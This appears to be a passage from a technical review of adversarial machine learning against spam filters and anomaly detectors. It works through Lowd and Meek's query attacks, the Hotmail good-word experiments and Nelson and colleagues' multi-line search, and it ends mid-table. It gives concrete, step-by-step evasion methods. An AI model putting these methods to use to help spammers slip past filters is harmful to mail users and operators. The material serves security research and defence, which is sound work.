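A procedure called FindWitness produces such a pair by starting at x⁺ and changing the features one at a time to their values in x⁻. The classifier flags the first input in this sequence and accepts the last, so one of the changes must alter its decision. The inputs just before and just after that change are a sign witness. Finding them takes at most n queries.

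Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and T is 4. The ideal instance is (3, 1, 2), which scores 6 − 1 + 1 = 6, so the classifier flags it. The attacker uses it as x⁺ and uses (0, 2, 0), which scores −2, as x⁻. Changing feature 1 from 3 to 0 gives (0, 1, 2), which scores 0 and is not flagged. After this single query, the attacker has a sign witness for feature 1 and knows that the feature's weight is positive.

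### Measuring the weights

Doubling all the weights and the threshold would not change any decision, so the attacker can learn only their relative sizes from queries. The attacker therefore sets the weight of feature 1 to 1. On this scale the true weights are (1, −0.5, 0.25) and the threshold is 2, but the attacker does not yet know the other two weights or the threshold.

The attacker next runs a binary search on feature 1, keeping the other two features fixed. The classifier flags the input when feature 1 is 3 and accepts it at 0, so the attacker tries 1.5 (accepted), then 2.25 (flagged), then 1.875 (accepted), and so on. After seven queries, the attacker knows the boundary is between about 1.99 and 2.02. The rest of the example uses the true value, 2, to keep the numbers simple.

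The attacker then lowers feature 1 by another 1, to reach (1, 1, 2). Since feature 1 has a weight of 1, this input has a gap of 1. If changing another feature by a distance d brings the input back to the boundary, that feature's weight has size 1/d. The attacker finds d with a line search, making larger and larger changes until the decision flips, then using binary search to find the exact point.

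| Feature | Input on the boundary | Distance | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, −1, 2) | 2, downward | −1/2 = −0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 6) | 4, upward | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The attacker finds the sign of each weight from the direction in which the score moves when the feature changes. Lowering feature 2 raises the score, so its weight is negative. The attacker can then calculate the threshold from any point on the boundary, for example 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 2, and now knows the whole classifier.

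A line search on a feature with a weight of zero would never end. To prevent this, the algorithm takes δ, the smallest relative weight it needs to detect, and first changes the feature by 1/δ in each direction. If neither change alters the decision, it records a weight of zero.

The results are approximate because a binary search stops after a finite number of steps. Lowd and Meek place the starting input's gap between 1 and 1 + ε/4 and measure each distance to within a factor of 1 + ε/4. The combined error is a factor of at most (1 + ε/4)², which is less than 1 + ε for any ε below 8. An attacker who knows size(c), the length of the classifier's description, can recover the weights exactly by setting both ε and δ to 2 to the power of −2 · size(c).

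### Changing only one feature

If the cost function is linear, an attacker who knows the weights needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ.

To see why, call the highest ratio r. Changing feature i by a distance dᵢ costs aᵢdᵢ and lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|dᵢ, which is no more than r times the cost. The same is true of any combination of changes, so lowering the score by gap(xᴬ) must cost at least gap(xᴬ)/r. The feature with the highest ratio achieves exactly this, and therefore

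MAC = gap(xᴬ) / maxᵢ(|wᵢ|/aᵢ)

In the example, the ideal instance scores 6 and the threshold is 4, so the score must fall by 2. The table shows how much each feature would have to change on its own to achieve this, and the cost of that change under two cost functions.

| Change to (3, 1, 2) | Cost if all prices are 1 | Cost if prices are 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| lower feature 1 by 1 | 1 | 4 |
| raise feature 2 by 2 | 2 | 2 |
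| lower feature 3 by 4 | 4 | 4 |

If changes to all features are penalized equally, the attacker lowers feature 1 and sends (2, 1, 2). If changes to feature 1 are penalized four times as heavily, the best choice is to raise feature 2 and send (3, 3, 2). Both inputs score exactly 4, which is the threshold, and the classifier accepts them because it flags only higher scores. In practice the attacker finds the end point with one more line search, starting from the ideal instance.

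The attacker can also use the costs of changing each feature to decide which weights are too small to matter. A suitable threshold, δ, is the lowest cost divided by the highest. A feature whose relative weight is below δ must have a lower weight-to-cost ratio than the sign-witness feature, so it cannot be the best choice. With equal costs δ is 1, and in the example two queries per feature are enough to rule out features 2 and 3 without measuring their weights.

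Lowd and Meek conclude that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, for any ε above zero. The number of queries for each line search grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the ratio between the weights. Nelson and colleagues summarize the total as n line searches, where n is the number of features. If each query halves the range on a logarithmic scale, narrowing a thousandfold range to within 1% takes 10 queries, so 1,000 features take about 10,000.

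An attacker who wants to learn the weights cannot do much better with an ordinary computer. In *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026), Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf explain that the number of distinguishable classifiers grows exponentially with n, while each answer supplies only one bit. Learning a linear classifier to accuracy ε therefore takes at least on the order of n log(1/ε) queries, and a known method matches this limit. Here ε is the share of normally distributed inputs on which the copy is wrong. Their quantum algorithm needs only on the order of log(n/ε) queries, but the classifier would have to process a quantum superposition of many inputs at once, and mail servers do not do this. The limit does not apply to an attacker who only wants to evade the classifier, and Nelson and colleagues found a search for this purpose that uses fewer queries and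 does not learn the weights.

### Why yes/no features are harder

Neither part of this method works when the features are yes/no. A spammer can delete "pills" only once, so if that does not lower the score enough, the spammer has to change other words too. Line searches are also impossible, because a word cannot be partly present. The attacker can only produce scores that are sums of whole weights, so there may be no message close enough to the boundary for a small weight to change the classification.

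A feature with no sign witness is irrelevant to the attacker, since changing it never alters a decision. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case.

Checking a proposed sign witness is easy, because it takes only two evaluations of the classifier. To show that finding one is hard, Lowd and Meek use subset sum, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ and a target t, it asks whether some of the numbers add up to exactly t. They turn this question into a linear classifier with n + 1 yes/no features. The first n have weights s₁, …, sₙ, the last has a weight between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, and the threshold is t. The last feature has a sign witness exactly when the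 subset sum problem has a solution:

- If some of the numbers add up to t, switch on the features for those numbers. The score is t, so the input gets through. Switching on the last feature raises the score to t + 0.5, and the classifier flags it.
- If the last feature has a sign witness, the accepted input has a score S of at most t, and S + 0.5 is greater than t. Since S and t are whole numbers, S must equal t, so the features that are on give a solution.

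For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the last feature matters if t is 11, because 3 + 8 = 11, but not if t is 10, because no combination adds to 10. A fast general method for finding sign witnesses would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

This theorem is about computing time, and it applies even to someone who can read all the weights, such as the filter's operator. It also limits attackers who use queries, because anyone who knows the weights can compute the answers to those queries. An attack that always found out in polynomial time whether a feature matters would therefore solve subset sum in polynomial time. But ACRE learnability limits only the number of queries, so NP-completeness alone does not rule out an attack that makes few queries but computes for a very long time.

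A different argument does rule it out. Imagine a filter with 20 suspicious words, ten with a weight of 1.01 and ten with a weight of 0.99. A 21st word has a weight of 0.01, and the threshold is 10.105. The filter blocks every message with 11 or more of the 20 words and accepts every message with nine or fewer. In a message with exactly ten, the 21st word changes the result only if those ten are the heavier words, which score 10.1 without it and 10.11 with it. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten words from 20, and as with Angluin's single string, an attacker who does not know the weights has to test them one by one. With 40 suspicious words, there are about 138 billion combinations.

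Researchers in learning theory have proved similar limits on exact learning. In *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries*, Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty (2014) cite a proof that identifying a linear classifier with weights of −1, 0 or 1 can take nearly 2ⁿ queries, almost as many as there are possible inputs, if the learner starts with no examples. When the weights are whole numbers from 0 to t, their own algorithm needs only polynomially many queries in n for any fixed t. Much of this difference comes from not knowing the signs of the weights. A learner who knew them could replace "contains the word" with "lacks the word" wherever the weight is negative, which would make all the weights zero or positive.

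The 21-word filter is easy to evade, however, since any message with nine or fewer of the suspicious words gets through.

### Removing and swapping changes

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for yes/no features therefore searches for a good message without trying to determine the weights. It assumes uniform costs, so every change from the ideal message costs 1. The attacker begins with x⁻, which gets through but may be an entirely different message, and gradually makes it more like the ideal one:

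1. Undo each change in turn, and keep the result if the message still gets through.
2. Undo two changes and make one new change instead, and keep the result if the message still gets through. Try this for every pair of changes and every unchanged feature.
3. Repeat both steps until neither produces an improvement.

In the example from the earlier sections, the ideal message is "cheap pills order now", which scores 4.6, and the threshold is 3.0. The attacker starts from a legitimate message, "now meeting regards", which differs from the ideal one in five words. The table includes the scores, but the attacker sees only the results.

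| Step | Message | Score | Result | Changes after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | now meeting regards | −1.9 | let through | 5 |
| restore "cheap" | cheap now meeting regards | −0.7 | let through | 4 |
| restore "pills" | cheap pills now meeting regards | 1.9 | let through | 3 |
| restore "order" | cheap pills order now meeting regards | 2.6 | let through | 2 |
| remove "meeting" | cheap pills order now regards | 3.7 | flagged | 2 |
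| remove "regards" | cheap pills order now meeting | 3.5 | flagged | 2 |
| remove both, delete "cheap" | pills order now | 3.4 | flagged | 2 |
| remove both, delete "pills" | cheap order now | 2.0 | let through | 1 |

The only change left is the deletion of "pills". Undoing it would restore the blocked advertisement, so the algorithm stops, having found the minimum under uniform costs. But if deleting a word costs 5 and adding one costs 1, the final message costs 2.5 times as much as the one it replaced. When costs are unequal, accepting every successful swap can therefore leave the attacker with a message that costs more than twice the minimum. Lowd and Meek prove their guarantee only for uniform costs.

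Each successful step reduces the number of changes by 1, so there are at most n steps. A round of tests takes at most on the order of n³ queries, so the whole search takes about n⁴ in the worst case. This number is polynomial but can still be very large. If a message has 20 changes and the vocabulary is 23,000 words, there are 190 pairs to remove and nearly 23,000 possible replacements for each, or more than 4 million swaps in one round.

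In their tests on filters trained with Hotmail messages, Lowd and Meek used a faster version with the same guarantee. If a word cannot replace two changes at one stage, the attacker never tries it again, because the changes still in the message only get better on average. The attacker can also divide the 20 changes into ten pairs and test only those, because at least one of the ten must be average or worse.

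### Why the result costs at most twice the minimum

The guarantee follows from an averaging argument. Let the worth of a change be the amount it lowers the ideal message's score. A message gets through exactly when the total worth of its changes is at least g, the gap of the ideal message.

Suppose the algorithm has stopped at a message y that has more than twice as many changes as the best message, x. Set aside the changes they share, and let u be the part of g that those changes do not cover. If x has a changes left, y has at least 2a + 1 left, because removing the same number from both cannot lower the ratio of y's changes to x's.

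All of y's remaining changes have positive worth, since the algorithm would have undone any that did not help. At least one of x's changes must also remain, because otherwise the shared changes alone would get a message through, and the algorithm would have undone one of y's other changes.

The algorithm could not undo any of *y*'s remaining changes, so if any one of them is left out, the others must be worth less than *u* in total. Grouping 2*a* of these others into pairs gives *a* pairs that are together worth less than *u*, so at least one pair is worth less than *u*/*a*.

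Because x gets through, the remaining a changes in x are together worth at least u. At least one of them must be worth u/a or more, which is more than that pair in y is worth. Replacing the pair with this change would give a message that still gets through and has one change fewer. The algorithm tests every such swap before stopping, so it could not have stopped at y. Its final message therefore has at most twice as many changes as the best one.

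The algorithm sometimes stops before it finds the smallest set of changes. Suppose the score must fall by 6 and the available changes are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker starts with a message that uses the three 2s, which is just enough. Undoing any one of them leaves 4, and replacing any two with a 3 gives 5. The filter blocks all nine of these queries (three removals and six swaps), so the search ends with three changes. The two 3s would have been enough, but reaching them would mean replacing three changes with two, which the algorithm never tries. If the attacker had started with changes worth 3, 2 and 2, swapping the two 2s for the other 3 would have found the minimum.

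Larger versions of this example come close to the limit of two. If the score must fall by 190, ten changes worth 19 each are enough, and so are 19 changes worth 10 each. An attacker who starts with the 19 smaller changes gets stuck there, because removing one reduces the score by only 180, and swapping two for one larger change reduces it by only 170 + 19 = 189. The cost is then 1.9 times the minimum.

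### What the attacker knows afterwards

With continuous features and a small enough δ, the attacker obtains a close approximation of the classifier's weights and threshold. The attacker can then use these weights to calculate the best change for getting a different advertisement past the classifier. Because the weights and threshold are enough to reproduce the classifier, researchers in 2016 reused these line searches to copy models.

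The search over yes/no features finds a message that gets through but reveals little else about the filter. In the "cheap pills order now" example, the queries provide sign witnesses for "pills", "meeting" and "regards", but the attacker still does not know whether "cheap", "order" and "now" count for or against a message, and knows little about the relative sizes of the weights. A spammer with a different advertisement would have to search again, because a change that was enough for one message may be too small for another.

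## Tests on filters trained with Hotmail messages, 2005

Lowd and Meek tested their search method for yes/no features, which disguises one message at a time, on two spam filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they used the same filters but looked for lists of words that would help almost any spam message get through.

### The filters and the attacker

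The training data were 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. Each user had labeled too few messages to train a personal filter, so Lowd and Meek trained one naive Bayes filter and one maximum entropy filter for everybody. The features were the words in the subject and body and many details from the headers. Almost 290,000 features remained after Lowd and Meek dropped those that occurred fewer than 10 times. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first eight days of May.

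They set both thresholds so that the filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high partly because users had mislabeled some messages or disagreed about what counts as spam. Lowering it to 5% required higher thresholds, which made the filters easier to beat. At 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

An outsider could not guess or control most of the 290,000 features, so the attacker worked with at most 23,000 English words that were both in a spell-checker's dictionary and among the filters' features.

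### Disguising one message

Each run started with one spam message and one legitimate message. The attacker first looked for a sign witness and, for this step alone, could use any word in the body of either message. Lowd and Meek then ran the faster version of their search, in which each word added or disguised counts as 1. They made 1,000 runs for each filter with each of three word lists: the full dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and 1,000 random English words. Because they knew the weights, they could calculate the MAC and measure how close the attacker came to it.

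| Filter and word list | Changes: median / maximum | Cost relative to MAC: median / maximum | Queries: median / maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, full dictionary | 23 / 723 | 1.136 / 1.5 | 261,000 / 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy, full dictionary | 10 / 49 | 1.167 / 1.5 | 119,000 / 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 / 761 | 1.105 / 1.5 | 25,000 / 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 / 72 | 1.108 / 1.5 | 10,000 / 95,000 |
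| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 / 759 | 1.120 / 1.5 | 23,000 / 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 / 64 | 1.158 / 1.5 | 9,000 / 78,000 |

More than half of the messages needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% extra, although the theory guarantees only that the number will be no more than twice the minimum. The minimum seems to be for the best message possible with the same word list, since shorter lists led to more changes but not to higher ratios. Naive Bayes took more queries because its weights were smaller. The attacker therefore needed more changes to get a message through and had more pairs of changes to test.

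Attacks using the 1,000-word lists took about a tenth as many queries as those using the full dictionary, and against the maximum entropy filter they needed only two more changes. A real spammer would not have the training mail that the common words came from, but random words worked about as well. On their conference poster, Lowd and Meek called the algorithms practical and suggested running queries in parallel. Their claim of practicality is plausible for the short lists, but with the full dictionary even the median run took more than the 100,000 test emails they considered reasonable for a large campaign.

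The table leaves out runs in which the attack could not start because the attacker found no sign witness. This happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because features outside the message body had too much influence on the result. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

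### Lists of good words

A spammer with many advertisements would rather have one list of words that helps all of them get past the filter. To compare lists, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words on a list have an average weight of −0.02, the spammer needs to add 50 of them.

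They began with passive attacks, in which the spammer sends no queries, and compared three ways of choosing words:

- random words from the dictionary
- words that are common in ordinary English
- words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam.

For ordinary English, they used Reuters news articles from 1987, word counts for written and spoken British English, and a list of the most common words in 1992 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The spam came from a public archive. The table shows how many words a spammer would need to get half of the blocked spam through. Some of the numbers are extrapolations, because no list had more than 1,000 words.

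| Source of English | Common words: naive Bayes / maximum entropy | Common in English, rarer in spam: naive Bayes / maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 / 1,420 | 112 / 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 / 2,110 | 133 / 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 / 1,040 | 159 / 256 |
| Usenet | 898 / 845 | 257 / 149 |

The table omits random dictionary words because they made messages look more like spam. On average, adding 132 of them raised a message's naive Bayes score by 1, doubling the median blocked message's distance above the threshold. With maximum entropy, it took 555 words to do the same. Lowd and Meek repeat Graham-Cumming's 2004 explanation that most email was now spam and much of that spam already contained random words, so a random word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, add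 that people use a more restricted vocabulary in their legitimate mail. But Wittel and Wu's random words had worked against SpamBayes, so the effect depends on the filter and the mail it has learned from.

Words that were common in English but rarer in spam did far better. Ranking words by the ratio of these two frequencies is close to how naive Bayes calculates its weights, and lists from all four sources could beat naive Bayes with fewer than 300 words. But the best source against one filter was the worst against the other, so a spammer who cannot query the filter cannot tell which source to use.

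### First-N and Best-N

A spammer who uses Graham-Cumming's active attack learns very little if the filter blocks every version of the message. Lowd and Meek avoid this problem by starting close to the threshold. They use FindWitness to change a legitimate message, one word at a time, towards a spam message until the filter flags it. The last two versions differ by a single word, so one is barely legitimate and the other is barely spam.

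The First-N algorithm adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely spam message. If the message gets through, the word has a negative weight and goes on the list. The search ends when the list has N words. It can fail if the word that separates the two versions has a very large weight, because the barely spam message may then be too far above the threshold for any other single word to bring it below. This rarely happened, and a spammer can always try again with different messages.

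First-N accepts any good word it finds, even one with a small weight, while Best-N looks for the N most useful words. Best-N first tests the whole dictionary on both messages, using the barely spam message to find good words and the barely legitimate one to find spammy words, which have positive weights. It then compares good words with spammy ones. Suppose the barely spam message scores 3.1 and the threshold is 3.0. Adding "order", with an invented weight of 0.7, raises the score to 3.8, and the algorithm then tries each good word to see whether it brings the score back below the threshold.

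| Good word added | Weight | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | −1.1 | 2.7 | let through |
| regards | −0.9 | 2.9 | let through |
| thanks | −0.4 | 3.4 | flagged |

The spammer cannot see the scores, but the results show that "meeting" and "regards" outweigh "order" and that "thanks" does not. A spammer who wants only two words can discard "thanks". If the spammer wants more, the algorithm keeps "meeting" and "regards" and compares the remaining good words with another spammy word. It stops when it has N words or when 10 spammy words in a row have made no difference. In the latter case, it fills the list with words chosen at random from those still under consideration.

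Lowd and Meek ran both algorithms 100 times against each filter. The table compares the results with the best passive lists. It gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

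Testing 23,000 words on two messages accounts for about 46,000 of the Best-N queries, and the comparisons account for the rest. First-N often needed fewer queries than its averages, and more than 60% of runs found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries. A spammer could probably reduce the number of Best-N queries by testing only the words with the highest and lowest ratios of frequency in ordinary English to frequency in spam, but might miss a few of the best words.

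### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

The maximum entropy filter made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail, but nine well-chosen words were enough to get a blocked message past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. The difference comes from the good words with the strongest weights. Good words had almost the same average weight in both filters (about −0.02), but the best one had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and only −0.13 in naive Bayes. A single word could therefore lower the maximum entropy score by 63% of the amount needed to get the median blocked message through.

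A spammer who is guessing will rarely find these words, so the maximum entropy filter was more resistant than naive Bayes to three of the four lists of words that were rarer in spam. A spammer who can query the filter finds the words easily, and the maximum entropy filter is then the weaker of the two.

Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by training another maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, reducing the variance of its Gaussian prior from 0.1 to 0.01. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries. For Best-N, that means about 14 to 18 words, still fewer than for naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might help further, but it would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

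### Retraining the filters

Lowd and Meek point out that looking for lists of unrelated words may not reveal the added words, because a spammer could hide them in normal text, for example by searching the internet for paragraphs that contain many of them. They also considered giving noisy answers to queries. The only defense they found effective was to retrain the filter frequently, so that words stop helping once spammers overuse them.

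To test this, they divided the 10,000 test messages into two halves. In the first half, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message as it was. They then retrained the filters on the original training mail plus this half, duplicating the new messages to give them more weight. Finally, they attacked the spam in the second half. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack than it originally blocked when there was no attack.

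| Filter | First-N words | Best-N words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, original | 62.5% less | 87.2% less |
| Maximum entropy, original | 99.8% less | 99.9% less |
| Naive Bayes, retrained | 0.02% more | 1.4% more |
| Maximum entropy, retrained | 0.3% more | 0.15% less |

Retraining removed almost all the damage and did not make the filters worse at catching ordinary spam. But the experiment covers only one round, with no spammer querying the retrained filter to find new words. Lowd and Meek assume "(and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can search. They also chose the number of duplicates that worked best on the test data, which may have made the results look better than they would be in practice. A real operator would first have to collect labeled examples of the attack.

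Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, found a similar benefit with a public collection of 36,674 messages. Adding up to 500 good words to half of the spam reduced the share of spam that a naive Bayes filter caught from 98.4% to 50.0%, roughly what it would be if the filter caught only the unaltered half. Putting just 10 good words into half of the training spam raised this share by about a third. However, they stress that retraining works only if the new spam contains the same good words as the training spam.

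Their own defense, which does not need retraining on attacks, sorts the words of a message into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups and flags the message if any group looks like spam. Added good words therefore cannot offset the spammy ones. With 500 good words added, the share of spam it caught fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%.

### Could spammers do this?

Lowd and Meek attacked filters they had built themselves, which relied mostly on words, but many working filters also use other evidence. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues replaced suspicious words with synonyms in 100 spam messages from May 2007. The number that got past DSPAM, which depends heavily on word statistics, rose from 25 to 53. For SpamAssassin it rose only from 25 to 31, and for Gmail from 15 to 23. SpamAssassin also checks links against lists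 of web addresses known from spam. A single link sometimes added more than 10 points to a message's spam score, and 5 were enough to block it.

Sending the test messages would have cost little. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied a forum where criminals offered to send spam for about $100 to $500 per million emails in 2010. At those prices, the 62,000 queries that Best-N needs against naive Bayes would cost between $6 and $31. It is harder to find out what happened to each message without the mail provider noticing.

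Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence on attacks on spam filters in the security magazine *Virus Bulletin* in February 2006. He found that companies' opinions depended on what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products were not Bayesian, said that added words could defeat Bayesian filters, while Process Software, whose product was Bayesian, said that such tricks had little effect. Graham-Cumming accepted that active attacks were very effective, but thought operators could easily stop them by giving spammers no feedback, such as non-delivery reports, error messages or requests for remote images. He also tested an attack of his own, which corrupts a filter's training with messages that each contain one meaningless word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that such attacks were real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

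Cutting off feedback to spammers can protect a personal filter such as POPFile or a company's private filter, but not a public mail service, where a spammer can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox.

In July 2006, *Virus Bulletin* published a much simpler attack on POPFile that needed no feedback. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so Guillion and Graham-Cumming added the word "one" 1,000 times to a blocked advertisement. The word was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam (a probability of 0.536 against 0.464). Each repetition multiplied the odds in the message's favor by about 1.15, and 1,000 repetitions multiplied them by about 10⁶². By the same arithmetic, 61 repetitions would have been enough to bring the message to even odds. Guillion and Graham-Cumming estimated that a random common word would work 50% to 80% of the time. An operator could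 prevent this by limiting how often the filter counts a word in one message. The attack would not have worked on the filters in the Hotmail experiments, because they recorded only whether a word was present.

The argument continued that October on a mailing list for Linux developers, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called Bayesian filters trivial to get around. In messages both titled *Re: Spam, bogofilter, etc*, Graham-Cumming (2006) and Cormack (2006) responded. Graham-Cumming asked whether Torvalds had followed any of the research. Cormack said he had seen no evidence for the claim, and that statistical filters made fewer errors of both kinds than many alternatives.

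Later studies of botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that send most spam, suggest that spammers did test their messages. For *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet in the winter of 2007–2008. They found a draft message sent to only four addresses at large email providers, and a revised version sent to the same four a few hours later. They suspected that the botnet's operator was checking the draft against the providers' filters. Such a check is a form of querying, but it uses far fewer messages than First-N or Best-N.

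The operators of another botnet, Cutwail, avoided the problem of getting feedback from a mail provider's filter. Stone-Gross and colleagues gained access to its servers in 2010 and found that each ran a copy of SpamAssassin, so customers could revise a message until it passed. A spammer with such a copy can make any number of queries without the provider noticing, but the answers are useful only if the provider's filter behaves similarly.

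## Evasion without learning the boundary, 2010 to 2013

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features measures every weight of a linear classifier and then changes only one feature. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed that an attacker can skip the measuring and search directly for an evading input that differs little from the original, even on many classifiers whose boundaries are too complicated to learn. A longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, published in a journal in 2012, adds results for other ways of measuring how much the input changes.

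### Convex regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as it does in a disc but not in a crescent. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the region it flags or the region it passes is convex. For a linear classifier, both regions are convex because the boundary between them is flat.

Many anomaly detectors have a convex passed region, since they model normal behavior and flag everything else. Nelson and colleagues give several examples:

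- A detector can draw a sphere around the normal data and flag whatever falls outside it.
- Some network monitors use principal component analysis (PCA), which fits a flat surface to normal traffic. They flag traffic that lies too far from the surface.
- A detector can estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. If the probability has a single peak and falls away like a bell curve, the passed region is convex.
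- A filter can combine several linear rules and flag an input if any of them fires. The passed region is then the overlap of several half-spaces (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary), and such an overlap is always convex.

If the filter flags an input only when all its linear rules fire, the flagged region is convex instead. The same is true of a detector that flags everything within a fixed distance of one known attack. A filter that flags two separate clusters of spam, with legitimate mail all around them, is not convex-inducing, because the flagged region is in two pieces and the passed region has holes.

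### Near-optimal evasion

Nelson and colleagues thought "ACRE" would be a misnomer because their algorithms do not reverse-engineer anything. They called the task near-optimal evasion and replaced "ACRE learnable" with "ε-IMAC searchable". A family of classifiers is ε-IMAC searchable if an algorithm can always find an input that passes and has an adversarial cost at most 1 + ε times the minimum, using a number of queries polynomial in n and L.

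L, which replaces the description lengths in Lowd and Meek's definition, is the number of binary-search steps that the attacker needs to pin down the minimal adversarial cost (MAC). The attacker starts with two bounds on it. The upper bound is the cost of x⁻, the input already known to pass. The lower bound is a cost at which the classifier still flags everything. Each step tests the geometric mean of the two, √(lower × upper), and replaces one of them. This halves the logarithm of their ratio, G. The search stops when the ratio is at most 1 + ε, so

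L = ⌈log₂( log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. If the bounds start a factor of 16 apart and the attacker wants to be within 1% of the minimum, log₂ 16 is 4 and log₂ 1.01 is about 0.0144. Their ratio is about 279, which lies between 2⁸ and 2⁹, so the search takes 9 steps.

### Why the boundary can be too expensive to learn

Suppose a detector monitors 20 measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1 in normal operation, and flags any input outside those limits. The inputs it passes form a box with 2²⁰ corners, just over a million. The operator may also have added rules that each slice off one small corner, where all 20 measurements are extreme at once. The region remains convex whichever corners are missing, and a query near one corner gives no information about the others. Learning the exact boundary therefore requires querying near every corner, and each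 extra measurement doubles the number of corners. Goldberg and Kwek (2000), in *The Precision of Query Points as a Resource for Learning Convex Polytopes with Membership Queries*, make the same point about flat-sided shapes in general, that the learner has to inspect every corner in case an undiscovered rule cuts it off.

An attacker may not need to know about any of the corners. If the ideal input has one measurement at 1.3 and the other 19 near 0.5, lowering that measurement to 1 gets the input past the classifier with the smallest possible change.

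Nelson and colleagues maintain that learning a convex region in general takes exponentially many queries, even if the learner accepts small errors and ignores the corners. They cite *Learning Convex Bodies Is Hard*, by Luis Rademacher and Navin Goyal (2009). That theorem supports the claim only indirectly, because it is about learners who receive random points from the region rather than choosing their own queries.

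### Testing only the corners

The search is easiest when the flagged region is convex and the cost is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes. All inputs that cost at most C form a "cost ball" around the ideal instance. This ball is a diamond with two features and an octahedron with three, and with n features it has 2n corners. At each corner, the attacker has changed only one feature, raising or lowering it by C/aᵢ, where aᵢ is that feature's weight.

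The attacker wants to know whether any input in the ball gets through. Nelson and colleagues prove that it is enough to query the corners. Take any input x that costs exactly C, and for each changed feature let

αᵢ = aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᴬ| / C

This is the share of the budget that x spends on feature i, so the shares add up to 1. Let eᵢ be the corner that spends the whole budget on feature i, in the same direction as x. Then

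x = ∑ᵢ αᵢeᵢ

The input x is a weighted average of corners, so if the classifier flags all of those corners and the flagged region is convex, it must also flag x. Any input with cost below C lies on a straight line between the ideal instance and some input with cost exactly C. The classifier flags both of those, so it also flags the input between them.

Querying the 2n corners is therefore enough to determine whether any input in the ball evades the classifier. If the classifier flags every corner, C is a new lower bound on the MAC. If it misses any corner, C is a new upper bound, and the attacker has an input that attains that bound.

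### Multi-line search

The multi-line search combines this test with binary search on the cost:

1. Set C to the geometric mean of the current bounds.
2. Query the corners at cost C, one direction at a time, and stop as soon as one gets through.
3. If the classifier flags them all, raise the lower bound to C. Otherwise, lower the upper bound to C and drop every direction that it flagged at this cost.
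4. Repeat until the bounds are within a factor of 1 + ε.

Dropping directions is safe because the set of instances the classifier flags is convex. If the classifier flags both the ideal instance and a point at cost C in some direction, it also flags every point between them, so no point in that direction evades it at a cost below C.

The linear classifier from the section on linear algorithms shows how little the attacker has to learn. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), its threshold is 4, the ideal instance is (3, 1, 2) and x⁻ is (0, 2, 0). If each unit of change in a feature adds 1 to the cost, x⁻ has a cost of 6. Suppose the attacker also knows that no instance with a cost of 0.375 or less evades the classifier. The upper bound on the minimum cost of evasion is then 16 times the lower bound.

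| Cost tested | Queries | Result | New bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | all six corners, with (1.5, 1, 2) last | only (1.5, 1, 2) gets through | 0.375 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 | (2.25, 1, 2) | flagged | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 1.06 | (1.94, 1, 2) | let through | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| 0.89 | (2.11, 1, 2) | flagged | 0.89 to 1.06 |

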